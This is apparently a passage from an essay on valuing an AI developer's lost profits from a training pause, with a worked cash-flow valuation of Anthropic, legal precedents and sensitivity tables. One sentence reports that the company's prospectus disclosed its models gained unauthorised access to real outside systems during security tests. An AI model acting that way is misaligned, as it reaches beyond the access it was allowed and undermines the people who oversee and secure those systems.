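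The judge had been sceptical at the hearing. PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reports that she said Musk would have no evidence of damages without the expert, and that she was not prepared to exclude the expert on the basis of a five-page motion. Nobody tested the figures. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to BTW Media's *Judge questions Musk’s $134bn OpenAI damages claim*.

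So a developer can probably get an unconventional AI valuation in front of an American jury. The ruling doesn't help the developer persuade that jury, and it doesn't bind a treaty tribunal. Wazzan also had an easier task than an expert in a pause case would have, because he was dividing up value that investors had already priced and didn't have to forecast what a stopped company would have earned.

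### A cash flow valuation from public figures

A DCF valuation of Anthropic can start from its third-quarter revenue, which is equivalent to $67.2 billion a year. Suppose revenue grows by 50 per cent in the first year and by 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent in the next four years. Suppose the company keeps 20 per cent of revenue as cash after all costs, investment and tax, and the discount rate is 12 per cent.

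The margin is fairly generous. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, before tax and the cost of staff shares, was 19 per cent in its best quarter and fell to 11 per cent in the next.

| Year | Revenue | Cash | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100.8bn | $20.2bn | $18.0bn |
| 2 | $141.1bn | $28.2bn | $22.5bn |
| 3 | $183.5bn | $36.7bn | $26.1bn |
| 4 | $220.1bn | $44.0bn | $28.0bn |
| 5 | $242.2bn | $48.4bn | $27.5bn |
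| All later years | grows 3% a year | grows 3% a year | $314.5bn |
| Total | | | $436.6bn |

For the later years, valuers use a formula for cash that grows at a steady rate for ever. They divide the next year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate:

49.9 / (0.12 – 0.03) = $554 billion

This is the value at the end of year 5. Discounting it for five years gives about $315 billion, or 72 per cent of the total.

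The next table uses different assumptions. Half growth means 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and double growth means 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent.

| Assumptions | Value today | Share from after year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $437bn | 72% |
| Half growth | $253bn | 69% |
| Double growth | $1,105bn | 76% |
| 11% margin | $240bn | 72% |
| 30% margin | $655bn | 72% |
| 10% discount rate | $572bn | 77% |
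| 20% discount rate | $216bn | 55% |
| Half growth, 11% margin, 20% discount rate | $71bn | 50% |
| Double growth, 30% margin | $1,657bn | 76% |

The highest value is 23 times the lowest, and each assumption has some support. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent in three months, which lends some support to assuming growth of 50 per cent a year. To reach the $1.3 trillion at which investors valued the business, an expert would have to assume that revenue doubles every year and that the margin is about 23 per cent. Anthropic would then be selling $650 billion of AI services a year by year 5, more than all but a handful of companies sell today.

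Changing one assumption at a time also makes the valuation look steadier than it is, because growth affects the margin. Suppose Anthropic plans its spending for $100.8 billion of revenue but sells only $84 billion. It saves about 15 cents in computing costs for each dollar it doesn't sell, but most other costs stay the same. The one-sixth shortfall in sales therefore cuts the year's cash by about 70 per cent, from $20.2 billion to $5.9 billion.

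### Falling prices and close rivals

Anthropic sells a series of models that become outdated quickly, but the DCF treats it as a single business whose sales rise smoothly. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a finished model would have earned $10 billion in its first year on the market. If its price dropped 13-fold a year and customers used three times as much of it each year, its revenue would fall by 77 per cent a year and total about $13 billion over five years. An expert who assumed steady revenue would claim $50 billion.

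A developer can prove a claim for a halted model fairly well, because nearly all the model's income comes early, but the claim is small. Most of the company's value lies in the models that will replace it. After the first couple of years, nearly all the income in the discounted cash flow forecast comes from products that don't exist yet.

Rivals make this worse for a developer that has to stop alone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If an American pause lasted a year and Chinese developers carried on at the same pace, customers could have a model as good as Anthropic's by about the fourth month and would pay only for the computers to run it.

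Customers would not all leave at once, because they also care about reliability, security and the trouble of switching, which benchmarks don't measure. But Anthropic's sales suggest that customers notice quality. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI had released an impressive one.

### Would the product have been allowed?

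All these figures assume that, without the pause, the developer would have been free to sell whatever it built. A state would attack that assumption first, and it could quote the developer. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to develop the next one.

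If a government unlawfully stops such work for 180 days, but a proper law would have imposed a 90-day wait anyway, the developer can claim for only the other 90 days. This resembles Windstream's second scenario, in which Ontario imposed its moratorium but froze the contract. The developer could answer that no such law existed, and that a company's suggestion to parliament does not bind it. That answer is convincing if nobody had drafted the law, but less so if it was about to pass.

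Anthropic said it might extend its voluntary training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Its prospectus disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A tribunal could reasonably conclude from this that the company would have held back some models on its own. If internal records show that managers gave a model a 60 per cent chance of passing its safety tests on time, the valuer should weight the model's forecast income by that probability, as with an unproven industrial process.

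The developer controls most of that evidence and knows what its tests found, while the state may know very little. A tribunal should therefore be wary of a developer that produces its sales forecasts but not its safety reports.

An ordinary forecast of sales and expenses also leaves out the cost of harm the model might cause. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer could still release it but would have to bear the liability itself. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing damage for which the developer would owe $500 billion. The expected cost is $5 billion a year, about a quarter of the first year's cash in the DCF. At a 12 per cent discount rate, the present value of paying that for ever is about $42 billion.

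When calculating lost profit, the valuer should deduct only harm that the developer would have had to pay for. A government that paused AI to prevent a catastrophe might argue that the product had negative value to society. That could be an excellent reason for the pause, and might decide whether the state owes compensation, but it does not measure the profit the developer lost.

### A pause for everyone or for one company

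The DCF can also show how much the loss depends on who else has to stop. One example is a one-year training ban during which Anthropic keeps selling its current models.

Suppose the ban binds every developer, and revenue stays at $67.2 billion for the year and then grows as planned. The business would be worth $402 billion instead of $437 billion, a loss of about $35 billion. If Anthropic also needed less research computing and so saved the equivalent of a fifth of its revenue, the loss would be about $23 billion.

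If the ban applies only to Anthropic, a third of its sales move permanently to rivals, and growth then resumes at the planned rates, the loss is about $169 billion, nearly five times as much. As in the example project, most of the loss comes from the customers who leave, not from the delay.

Anthropic seems to see the difference the same way. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that a slowdown must cover the whole industry to do any good. The six-week delay in November was an exception, but it was much shorter than Raschka's three months.

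Losses from a ban on one company are easier to estimate than losses from a pause that stops every developer, because the company's rivals keep selling and their growth gives a rough idea of what it lost. When every developer stops, there is no such comparison. The parties could still agree on payments that depend on later sales, as LEAG and Germany did, but they would have to decide in advance how much of any later weakness in sales to attribute to the pause.

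### The developer's best answer

Actual sales of $33 billion in nine months are much better evidence than the forecast for Tethyan's unbuilt mine. The developer has paying customers, has released several generations of models and has more money than it needs for the next few years. OpenAI's 2025 result also suggests that company forecasts are not always inflated.

This argument is right about the near future. A tribunal that called next quarter's sales of an existing model speculative would be demanding more proof than *Eiser* or most other awards require. Tribunals should probably accept a forecast of about a year for products already on sale, with some reduction for falling prices.

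Even then, the developer has to prove that the pause caused the drop in sales. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter that began the day after the US government lifted its June order against two Claude models. A claimant would naturally blame the order for the slowdown, but the state could point to Mowshowitz's other explanations, including weaker models, a strong rival and a possible summer dip.

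The argument gets weaker with each further year of the forecast, and most of the money is in the later years. The first year's cash is $18 billion of the $437 billion valuation, or about 4 per cent. A developer that claimed only this part would have a better case than most owners of halted projects. If it also claimed the other 96 per cent, the tribunal would have to value models that nobody has trained, when nobody can predict their prices and parliament has not yet written the safety laws that would apply to them.
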